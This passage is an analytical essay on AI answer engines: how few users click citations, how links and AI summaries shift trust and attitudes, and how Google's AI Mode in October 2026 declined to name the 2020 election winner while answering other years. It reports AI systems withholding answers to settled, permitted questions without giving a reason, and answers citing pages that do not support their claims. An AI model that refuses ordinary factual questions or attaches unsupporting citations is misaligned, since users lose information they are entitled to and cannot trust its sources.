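An answer engine that passed such a test would still make some mistakes. A citation exposes a mistake only to someone who looks at the source, and few people seem to do so. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% brought up an AI Overview. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked ordinary results less often when an Overview was there (8% of visits against 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing (26% against 16%).

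These figures are approximate. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview, so some people may have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded. It also counted only the first three links in each Overview. Overviews appear more often for questions and long queries, which may lead to fewer clicks even without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same data for the form of the query and each person's habits. Searches with an Overview still had roughly half the odds of a click on a result, though the gap narrowed as queries got longer. Contested questions usually take more than two or three words, so the difference may be smaller for them.

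Two field experiments in 2026 tested whether the Overviews cause the drop. In one, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, and people who couldn't made 0.61. The Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 0.23 per search, or 38%. The people without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, and most hadn't worked out what the researchers were testing.

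Wang, Gleason and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,100 people, which Lazuk (2026) summarises in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals*. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Limiting another group to AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points. The restriction lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*. People in this group had less trust in what they found, felt less in control, and complained about the range of sources and the difficulty of reaching particular websites. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points.

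Agarwal and Sen moved some participants to AI Mode, and many of them dropped out or found a way around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in ordinary Google search, according to PPC Land. People who choose AI Mode may like it better than these participants, who were forced to use it.

### Is a missing click a missing check?

Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol has no reason to open a source. Search researchers call leaving without a click "good abandonment" when the person has found what she came for.

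Readers could also be checking sources more often on contested questions than the 1% average suggests. If one visit in a hundred concerned a contested question, and people opened a source every time, the average would be 1% even if nobody opened one on any other visit. That is unlikely, but Pew didn't separate contested questions from the rest, so its figure can't rule it out.

Readers can also check an answer without clicking a citation. A patient may notice that the linked page belongs to a hospital, search again in different words, or ask her doctor. If she searches again, Pew's data show only that she kept using Google. People also click links for reasons other than checking, such as to buy a ticket after reading an answer about a music festival.

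The experiment with hidden Overviews is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to see them or not. For every 100 searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it opened 23 fewer pages. But the people who opened more pages had no summary to check, so the experiment shows only that Overviews reduce reading. Even people who never meant to check anything miss what they would have learned by comparing pages.

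Since December 2026, Google has shown website owners their clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. But clicks don't show what a visitor wanted. To find out whether people check answers, researchers have to give them faulty ones and see who notices.

### Trusting links that don't hold up

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how people respond to AI search answers with faulty references. They recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults and showed them text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, including whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. They varied whether the text had links and whether the references were accurate or were broken, invalid or made up.

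Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and bad links raised both as much as good ones did. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so the links encouraged some of them to look more closely, but not enough to make them trust the bad references less.

Links clearly increased trust in only one of the experiment's five policy debates, the one about civilian oversight of the police. They made no clear difference on gun control, immigration, healthcare or taxes. This may be because people already had firm opinions on those subjects, in which case links would be most persuasive on disputes new to the reader. But each topic had less data than the experiment as a whole, so Li and Aral could have missed smaller effects.

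In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers, and some of the citations were random. Even the random ones raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they had chosen whether to check, so checking may have made them doubtful, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

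*Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from people who compared two answers to their own question. Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the citations weren't assigned at random and a long, thorough answer may contain more citations of every kind. Still, training a model on votes like these can teach it to add links whether or not they support anything. About one claim in nine in AI Overviews already lacks support from the cited pages.

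### What readers come away with

Trust in AI answers matters partly because the answers can change what people believe. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. After a shift of that size, the average person who read about benefits would be more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

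Summaries that stressed harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes. Each summary favored one side, so the study doesn't show what a balanced one would do. It also didn't compare the summaries with an equally slanted list of search results, though Epstein's experiments suggest that such a list would be about as persuasive.

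A shift in views seen in one experiment may not last in ordinary life, where people hear from many other sources. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment. The two findings could both be right, because people may hold political views more firmly than views on a health topic they have barely thought about.

Written answers may also affect which questions people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared web search with a conversational search system in two experiments, with 115 and 223 people. Those who used the conversational system asked more questions that favoured the opinion they already held, and the effect was stronger when the model shared that opinion. Li and Aral point out that in such comparisons people get different information as well as a different format, so either could be the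 cause. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) examined 2.8 million search results and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category.

In experiments with more than 10,000 people in all, Melumad and Yun (2025) had participants learn about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or web links, and then write advice for someone else. Those who had read a summary wrote shorter and less original advice, and other people were less willing to follow it, even in experiments where both groups had received the same facts. The researchers attribute this to people understanding information better when they have to find and combine it themselves, which is close to Shah and Bender's argument for friction.

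Gardening isn't a contested topic, however, and original advice can be wrong. A patient who remembers one accurate sentence about insulin may be safer than one who forms her own detailed theory from six websites.

An experiment at the *Washington Post* is more encouraging about written answers. In October and November 2024, before launching AI answers in its search, the newspaper showed 26,639 readers ordinary results and another 10,922 ordinary results plus an AI answer with links to up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) finds that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and gave them more information in common. But all the articles came from one newspaper, so readers could see more of them without seeing more sides of a dispute. The newspaper's editors had also vetted everything the system could cite, whereas nobody vets the web this way.

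### Leaving a page to judge it

Professional fact-checkers assess a source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. This method, called lateral reading, is faster than studying the source closely. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, observed ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students as they evaluated websites.

In one task, historians, students and fact-checkers compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The names sound equally official. Historians and students tended to stay on the two sites and judge them by their design, web addresses or references, and most of the students thought the breakaway group was more reliable. The fact-checkers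 soon opened new tabs, searched for the organisations' names and found out how they differed.

This suits Goldman's novice, who can find out who runs and funds a site without knowing whether its claims about insulin are true.

People can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In a study of 499 students in high school government classes, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that students who took six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online sources than students who didn't. But students in a classroom exercise have been told to evaluate a source. Someone with a question about fasting only wants an answer, and she may not bother to read laterally even if she knows how.

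A reminder at the right moment may help readers check. In a simulated social media feed, Panizza and colleagues (2022) showed some people a pop-up that advised them to consult other websites and look beyond the first search results. Across two experiments with 5,387 people, the pop-up led more people to use these techniques, but it improved their judgement only when they didn't know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved judgement more generally, which suggests that many could check but lacked a reason to.

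Searching online made people more likely to believe false stories in Aslett's experiments, but the effect of a search depends on what they type. A search for "engineered famine" returns pages that use the phrase, whereas a search for the website that published the story, as in lateral reading, is more likely to show who runs it.

A written answer makes this harder because it may cite eight or ten pages, and the reader would have to look up each one. She could ask the answer engine about its sources, but it would be evaluating pages it had chosen itself. A plain search for the organisation's name is more independent and takes only a few seconds per source.

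### Six aids, applied to one sentence

An answer engine can do some of this work in advance. Suppose its answer says "People with type 2 diabetes lost weight by fasting", based on one invented trial. The engine could add at least six things.

| Aid | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| A link beside the claim | The trial report, linked at the end of that sentence |
| The supporting passage | "Participants lost 4 kg on average. Twenty of the sixty left early." |
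| A note on the source | A university ran the trial and paid for it |
| The strongest opposing source | A review that found no advantage over an ordinary diet |
| Visible confidence | "Low confidence: one small trial" |
| A suggested question | "Did the trial include anyone who takes insulin?" |

In May 2026, Google announced more links right next to the words they relate to (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). On desktop computers, hovering over a link also shows the name of the website or page, because Google had noticed that people hesitate to click if they don't know where a link goes. Budaraju gives no figures for the effect of either change.

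Links can help people resist a wrong answer. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that participants relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when it provided sources. This is compatible with Li and Aral's apparently opposite result, because they measured how much people trusted an answer. A link can raise trust in general while still giving the few who open it a chance to find the error.

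Quoting the supporting passage lets readers compare the claim with the source's own words in a few seconds, without clicking through. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people judge whether claims were true, using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Original text therefore seems a safer aid than another paragraph from a model. Quotations can still mislead, because the software decides where they begin and end. Google's extract about seizures left out "Do not:" but would still have passed as a quotation from the University of Utah.

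The evidence for source labels is disappointing. Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested a browser extension that put credibility ratings beside links to news sites. On average, the ratings neither improved the quality of the news people read nor reduced their false beliefs, though there were signs of improvement among people who read the most unreliable news. A note such as "this company sells a fasting app" could work better than a coloured badge because it tells readers why they should be careful, but the experiment didn't test such notes.

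Budaraju reports that in early tests, people were significantly more likely to click a link when Google labelled it as coming from a publication they subscribe to. This fits Levy's view that people start from the sources they already trust. The label could also lead a farmer and an environmentalist who ask about a meat tax to each read their usual paper.

**Opposing sources.** Si and colleagues also had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People then relied less on wrong explanations, but they did no better than people who had only the retrieved passages. A link to someone who holds the opposing view might be more useful than a model arguing both sides, because that person knows the best arguments and the reader can look them up by name.

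On a settled question, such a link would create false balance, so the engine has to recognise the kind of disagreement before it offers the link. Models often fail to recognise this.

**Visible confidence.** Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence parts of some answers in orange and, for some readers, also highlighted high-confidence parts in green. Both versions reduced trust, but orange alone reduced it more. A company that wants people to like its answers might see this as a reason not to show confidence at all.

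But lower trust is an improvement only if it leads readers to reject more false claims than true ones. Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and a reader believes them all. She is right about 90. If orange text makes her suspicious and she rejects one claim in five at random, she will on average accept 72 true claims and reject two false ones, judging 74 claims correctly. If the colours are accurate, and she rejects six of the false claims and only two of the true ones, she judges 94 correctly. Researchers can't distinguish these two outcomes by measuring trust alone.

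Studies that measured accuracy are more favourable. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to research product comparisons. Those who used a language model were quicker than those who used ordinary search, but they made worse decisions when the model was wrong. Colouring the doubtful information helped them spot errors and choose better, with little effect on anything else.

Wording can also affect how much readers rely on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. A developer might prefer impersonal phrases because they sound more professional, but they would be less useful.

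**Suggested questions.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) ran a Lateral Reading Track in 2024. Systems read a news article, wrote ten questions that a careful reader should ask about it, and looked for pages with the answers. The next year's track, called DRAGUN, also asked for a short report with citations to help a reader judge the article. Human assessors graded the results. The grades measure whether a system can write good questions, but not whether people who see the questions make better judgements.

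There is some evidence that readers do check. Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge the logic of socially divisive statements. Those who received questions from an AI system about a statement were better at recognising faulty reasoning than those who received an explanation from a system that was always right. Logic is easier to test this way than medical evidence because everything the reader needs is in the statement. A patient who sees the question about insulin still has to find out whether the trial included people like her. Google's new suggestions for further reading would help her if they led to the trial report, but Budaraju describes them as links to other aspects of a topic, such as a case study of a restored stream for someone interested in green cities.

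A short warning before people read may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which people read a general warning and then talked to a model that tried to change their minds. The benefit resembles that of the warning about false balance in Schmid's experiments. But unlike that model, most answer engines aren't trying to persuade, and people would soon scroll past a warning that appeared above every answer.

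### Does this make errors the reader's problem?

All six aids still rely on the reader to do the final check. An obvious objection is that a company writing answers for billions of people shouldn't respond to complaints about errors by pointing to the link. The click data support this objection. If a million people read a wrong sentence about insulin, and one in a hundred opened the source and noticed the mistake, 990,000 would still be misinformed.

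Checking every claim would also defeat the purpose of asking. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims, so at two minutes each, checking them would take about 26 minutes, longer than reading a few pages from a list. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree, so an unsupported citation may do the most harm to people with the least practice judging sources.

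But links also help people other than the person who asked the question. Broadcasters were able to find that Copilot had relied on an old story about NATO because they could open the page it cited. A journalist or doctor who finds a mistake can report it, and a correction then helps people who never click. Leaving out sources would give readers less to do, but it would also make it much harder for outsiders to hold the company to account.

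The company therefore has to make the answer safe for someone who reads it once and leaves. For the fasting question, the warning about insulin belongs in the text, in plain words, not behind a link or in a suggested question. The aids can then direct a reader with a few spare minutes to the claims that matter most to her and that the engine rates least certain, instead of marking all 13 claims with the same small icon.

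The objection is weaker for questions of value. When a reader asks whether to restrict meat consumption, the engine should verify the figures on methane so that she doesn't have to. But it can leave her to weigh the cost to farmers against how quickly emissions fall, because that judgment isn't the engine's job.

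## Who decides that a question is contested?

On 28 October 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, Americans who asked Google's AI Mode who had won the presidential elections of 2016 and 2024 got the answer Donald Trump. When they asked about 2020, it sent them to official records. The 2020 question also has a settled answer, but Google's system treated it differently, and nobody outside the company could see whether a person, a rule or a software fault was responsible.

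### The refusal of October 2026

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, traces the first screenshots to a Bluesky user late on 27 October. One, posted at 11:31 p.m. Eastern time, showed Google's AI declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Another, posted minutes later, showed it declining to name the winner in 2020. The next day, the writer Charles C. Mann asked AI Mode who won in 2020 and in 2024, about a minute apart, changing only the year. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, quotes both replies. The 2020 reply referred Mann to results certified by the Federal Election Commission, while the 2024 reply named Trump and cited CNN.

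The refusal affected only AI Mode and, as far as anyone could tell, only connections from the United States. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that the Gemini app named Biden and gave the vote totals on the same day. Ars Technica got direct answers from AI Mode when it used VPNs to make its connection appear to come from Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. AI Mode also named Biden for a Fast Company reporter in Britain, until she switched her VPN to the United States.

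AI Mode treated the two 2020 candidates alike. Molloy found that "Did Joe Biden win in 2020?" and "Did Trump win in 2020?" both led to the official records, although it had answered "yes" for Trump and "no" for Hillary Clinton when asked about the 2016 election.

A little after 1 p.m. on 28 October, Google conceded that the reply wasn't very helpful. It later blamed a "technical gap". Google said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones. It said these checks had gone wrong for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. By 6:35 p.m., 19 hours after the first screenshot, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

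The cause is less certain. Molloy guesses that the check failed and AI Mode fell back on a referral. This would explain why the 2024 question, which always came with a card of Associated Press results, caused no problem, and perhaps why Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, appeared in the first screenshot. It doesn't explain the answers abroad, unless Google runs the check only for American users, and Google hasn't said whether it does.

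Others suspected a political motive. The writer Zeke Hausfather said Google had "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner. Google had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, YouTube had paid $24.5 million to settle his lawsuit, and Google Maps labels the Gulf of Mexico "Gulf of America" for users in the US. These facts show that Google had a motive to please the president, but they don't show whether it acted on that motive or a database lookup failed. The trouble with the 2022 races counts slightly in Google's favour, because hiding whether a senator from Alaska faces re-election would do little for Trump. But the only evidence of that trouble is one screenshot and Google's own statement.

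### Answers withheld without a reason

In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit Gemini's responses to questions about elections, and in 2024 it applied similar limits to AI Overviews. A user who got no answer that year could look up the policy. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes Google's plans for this year's vote, including official data on polling places and live results, but gives no rule for when AI Mode or AI Overviews will decline to answer.

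Users often get no explanation either. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports on more than 17,000 results that Shir Weinbrand collected in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. Others produced only the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", most often when the search concerned a politician or a sensitive political topic. Users can't tell from the message whether Google had too little reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer.

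Researchers in Germany tried to find the rule for when Google shows AI Overviews on election questions, but couldn't. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, ran almost 4,500 searches in July 2026 about three upcoming state elections. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that election questions produced AI Overviews much less often than non-political ones. Questions about parties and candidates produced them 40% to 50% of the time, and questions about opinion polls never did. Overviews were also rarer for Saxony-Anhalt than for Berlin or Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. AlgorithmWatch concludes that Google takes special measures for elections. That is a fair inference about elections as a whole, but the gap between the states may not reflect a decision by Google. The software may, for example, have found fewer good pages about Saxony-Anhalt. Google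 replied only that its AI features are neutral and objective by design and don't appear for every search.

Google's behaviour changed while States United, an American non-profit, was testing it for *AI and Elections* (2026). Researchers put voters' questions to Google AI and ChatGPT in two rounds. In September and October 2025 they collected 497 responses about registration and election dates in six states, and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026 they asked a longer list of questions in three of those states and found no errors in 402 responses.

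Part of that improvement comes from how they counted. At least 79 of the 402 responses were bare lists of links, which contain no statement that could be wrong. The questions and states also differed between the rounds. ChatGPT still wrote full answers, so its zero is better evidence of progress, but it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United said that a voter may see one Republican and one Democrat and assume nobody else is running. An answer that omits candidates can limit the options a voter considers, even if it treats the listed candidates evenly.

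On or around 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with nine words of text and a list of links, instead of written summaries, which had averaged 224.5 words. Summaries returned on a few days later that month and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, so voters had more sources to open but no guidance on which was official. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's election website, but none of the links-only replies mentioned it in their text.

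States United asked Google AI why the format had changed. The reasons in the reply included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable. States United treats these as Google's own rationale, but that gives the reply too much weight, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a product decision without any record of how the company made it.

None of the questions in these tests, such as when Michigan holds its primary, was contested. Google seems to have been cautious about elections as a whole topic because errors there do real harm. A filter that blocks a whole topic can't distinguish "When is the primary?" from "Who should win it?", so it blocks the safe answer too.

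### Three criteria from the classroom

Teachers also have to decide which questions to teach as controversial, explaining the competing answers without endorsing any, and which to teach as settled. Philosophers of education have debated three criteria for deciding.

**People in fact disagree.** This criterion is the easiest to observe, but Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that it would make even the shape of the Earth controversial if enough people denied that it was round, however bad their reasons. With answer engines, people can also manufacture the disagreement. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that campaigns now structure their material so that AI models will use it. If an engine judged disagreement by the pages it retrieved, a campaign could make it treat a question as contested by publishing enough pages.

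**Reasonable people can disagree on the evidence.** Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand defended this criterion in 2008. He argued that schools should above all teach children to think and act on good reasons, and that a teacher who presents a question as open when the reasons clearly favour one answer undermines that aim. Hand applies the criterion to moral questions too, so a question about values isn't automatically open. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and people tend to find their own side's arguments more reasonable than their opponents'. The scientists who dismissed a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in early 2020 thought they were applying this standard.

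One criterion is that a question is contested if public institutions have taken no position on it. On this view, a teacher shouldn't use her authority over pupils to settle what citizens are still deciding, but she may teach as settled what the courts, the legislature or the constitution has settled. The criterion is easy to check and doesn't depend on the teacher's opinions, but it can give odd results. On 14 June 2026, Swiss voters rejected, by 55% to 45%, a proposal to keep the country's population below 10 million. Hertweck notes in *Restricted (Over)view* that supporters called it the "sustainability initiative" and opponents the "chaos initiative". The vote decided the law but didn't show that the 45% who supported the proposal were wrong about immigration, so it would have been a mistake for an answer engine to stop describing their case the next day.

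Google Maps already relies largely on official sources for place names. When the US government changed its official database, Google began showing Americans "Gulf of America" and, this summer, "Lake America" for Lake Ontario. This approach lets whoever is in power change the names people see, and people in different countries see different names for the same place.

Applied to the three test questions, the criteria diverge:

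| Criterion | Who won in 2020? | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Should meat consumption be restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in fact disagree | Contested, because millions deny the result | Contested | Contested |
| Reasonable people can disagree on the evidence | Settled | Partly open, though the danger for people on insulin is settled | Most of the climate science is settled, and the choice between values is open |
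| Public institutions have taken no position | Settled by the courts and Congress | Depends on whether the health authorities have issued advice | Open in most countries, and closed wherever a legislature has acted |

Only the first criterion could justify AI Mode's treatment of the 2020 election. That criterion would also require referrals for vaccines and the Moon landings, so Google can't have been applying it consistently.

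The third criterion can misclassify the question about fasting. If a health authority had issued no advice, the question would count as contested even after a large trial had answered it. If the authority had issued advice ten years ago, the question would count as settled even if newer trials contradicted that advice. On meat, the criterion would give people in different countries different answers. Denmark plans to tax livestock emissions from 2030. An engine that treated this as settling the matter would present the debate as settled to Danes and open to the French, although the arguments are the same in both countries.

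The second criterion gives the most sensible results on all three questions, but it is the hardest to apply without bias. The other two are still useful as evidence. Certified results are very good evidence of who won an election. Widespread disagreement is a reason to report the disagreement and explain the evidence more fully, even when it is no reason to withhold the answer.

### Company, user or auditor

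The companies that run AI assistants now decide which questions are contested. They have to, because an assistant must classify a question within seconds, and only the company can see how its system does this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules on neutrality, but a rule to be neutral on contested questions doesn't identify which questions are contested.

For practical questions about voting, companies already rely partly on outside sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT uses registration rules and deadlines from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles them with state and local officials. Google also uses its data. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Anthropic shows a banner that links to Democracy Works' TurboVote service and warns that Claude's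 information may be out of date. This works well because an election office sets the deadline and is responsible for publishing it, but no office is responsible for the answer on fasting, still less on a meat tax.

Users could decide through settings. A patient might choose to see only sources, and a farmer might ask for the main positions without a verdict. Settings would suit people who want different amounts of help, but they would work poorly for deciding whether a fact is settled, since someone who marked the 2020 election result as "contested" would get false balance. Most people also don't change their settings, so the company would still decide for them by choosing the default.

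The engine may also infer a preference that nobody chose. States United tested this with a Google account that had a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. The links it received were broadly similar to those in a private session, averaging 1.9 state government links per response against 1.6. But all 79 replies to that account came after the change of format and contained no written answer, so the test couldn't show whether Google would have worded an answer differently for that account.

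Outside auditors can check a company's classifications and publish the ones they dispute, though they can't classify a question while the user waits. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traces what five AI models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and lists several other audits of the midterms, including MIT's LLM Election Observatory. Auditors have their own interests, however. AlgorithmWatch had joined a formal complaint against AI Overviews before it ran its German study. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but it is a reason to want more than one auditor.

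Researchers' limited access to what users see is the larger problem. Hertweck's team ran 192,976 automated searches on Google and Bing about the Swiss proposal. Bing returned AI summaries for about 80% of queries in the first days and almost none after that. Microsoft may have detected the automated searches and served them different pages, so the team couldn't tell how often real users saw a summary. Google also changed its page layout often, which hid citations from the team's software, but the researchers recovered them from saved copies.

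### What governments require

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

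In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance that makes the two principles a condition of contracts. Agencies must obtain documents from the supplier, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. A supplier can meet much of the requirement through disclosure and doesn't have to hand over the model itself.

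Defenders of the order can point out that a government may choose what it buys, and that the first principle is hard to fault. The main objection is that the order decides a contested question while requiring neutrality. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. Many social scientists regard these concepts as subjects of research, with evidence for and against particular claims. The order doesn't govern Google's public search engine, but a company that sells one model to both government agencies and the public has a reason to train it to satisfy the agencies.

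The government's own chatbot, America.gov, shows how difficult the first principle is to apply. It runs on Gemini and Grok and helps people find federal services. On 29 September 2026 it told journalists that Biden had won in 2020, contradicting the president. Lotz asked again the next morning and got a refusal: "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). A colleague in Arkansas still got the original answer, and by the time the article appeared, Lotz did too.

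David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered several innocent explanations. He said the question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so its response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation for evaluating AI, accepted that chance could explain it but said the chatbot's instructions might also favour the president's views. The agency in charge didn't immediately answer questions about those instructions. When the state decides what is contested, it can have a stronger interest in the answer than any company does.

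The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and media pluralism, among other things, but it doesn't list contested questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that Google had to assess AI Overviews before launching them, and says it is unclear whether Google did. Approved researchers can request a company's internal data about such risks, under rules that took effect 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch considers enforcement too weak.

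Stronger enforcement, however, could lead companies to avoid penalties for bad answers by giving no answer. After AlgorithmWatch and others complained to the German regulator, AI Overviews on political topics seemed to become rarer, though AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether the complaint was the reason. The courts may add to this pressure. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for allegedly defamatory statements in AI Overviews, in a preliminary ruling that eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* describes as not final. This kind of liability applies to false statements about people, so it doesn't cover an accurate answer that leaves out one side.

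Britain has approached AI search mainly as a matter of competition. Hertweck notes that its Competition and Markets Authority is requiring that publishers be able to keep their material out of AI summaries. This protects publishers' bargaining power, but AI summaries could then lose careful reporting, as Gemini's answers already have. British broadcasters' duty of due impartiality doesn't apply to answer engines, and extending it would require a regulator to decide when Google has been fair. Hertweck warns that Switzerland's draft law on search engines might not cover the answers they generate.

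### Telling a fault from a policy

Outsiders can rule out chance as the cause of a pattern of refusals. Suppose an engine refuses election questions at random 20% of the time, whatever the year. The probability that it would refuse ten questions in a row about 2020 and answer all ten about 2024 is 0.2¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about one in 91 million. This assumes that each reply is independent, so a tester would need to vary the wording and the time of day to avoid stored answers. But a failed check or a deliberate rule could produce the same pattern, and more tests of this kind won't show which one did.

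Giving a reason for each refusal would help. Google could replace "not available for this search" with one of three messages: it found too little reliable information, a system failed, or its policy is not to answer. It could also publish a list of the topics it treats specially, the countries where it does so, and the date of every change. If that list had omitted the 2020 election in October, a deliberate refusal would have contradicted a public statement, and a regulator could have acted on the contradiction.

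After a failure, the company should publish when it began, which questions and countries it affected, and what change ended it. An independent auditor could check that account against the system's logs. If Google's explanation is right, the logs for 28 October should contain failed lookups for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races, along with whatever difference let users in France and Canada get an answer. If there was a rule against naming the winner, the auditor should find an instruction or a blocked term, with a date and the name of whoever approved it.

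Companies may object that disclosure would help people manipulate their systems. That is a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret and show the logs only to auditors, but a weak one for hiding that a topic gets special treatment, because anyone can discover that by changing one digit in a question.
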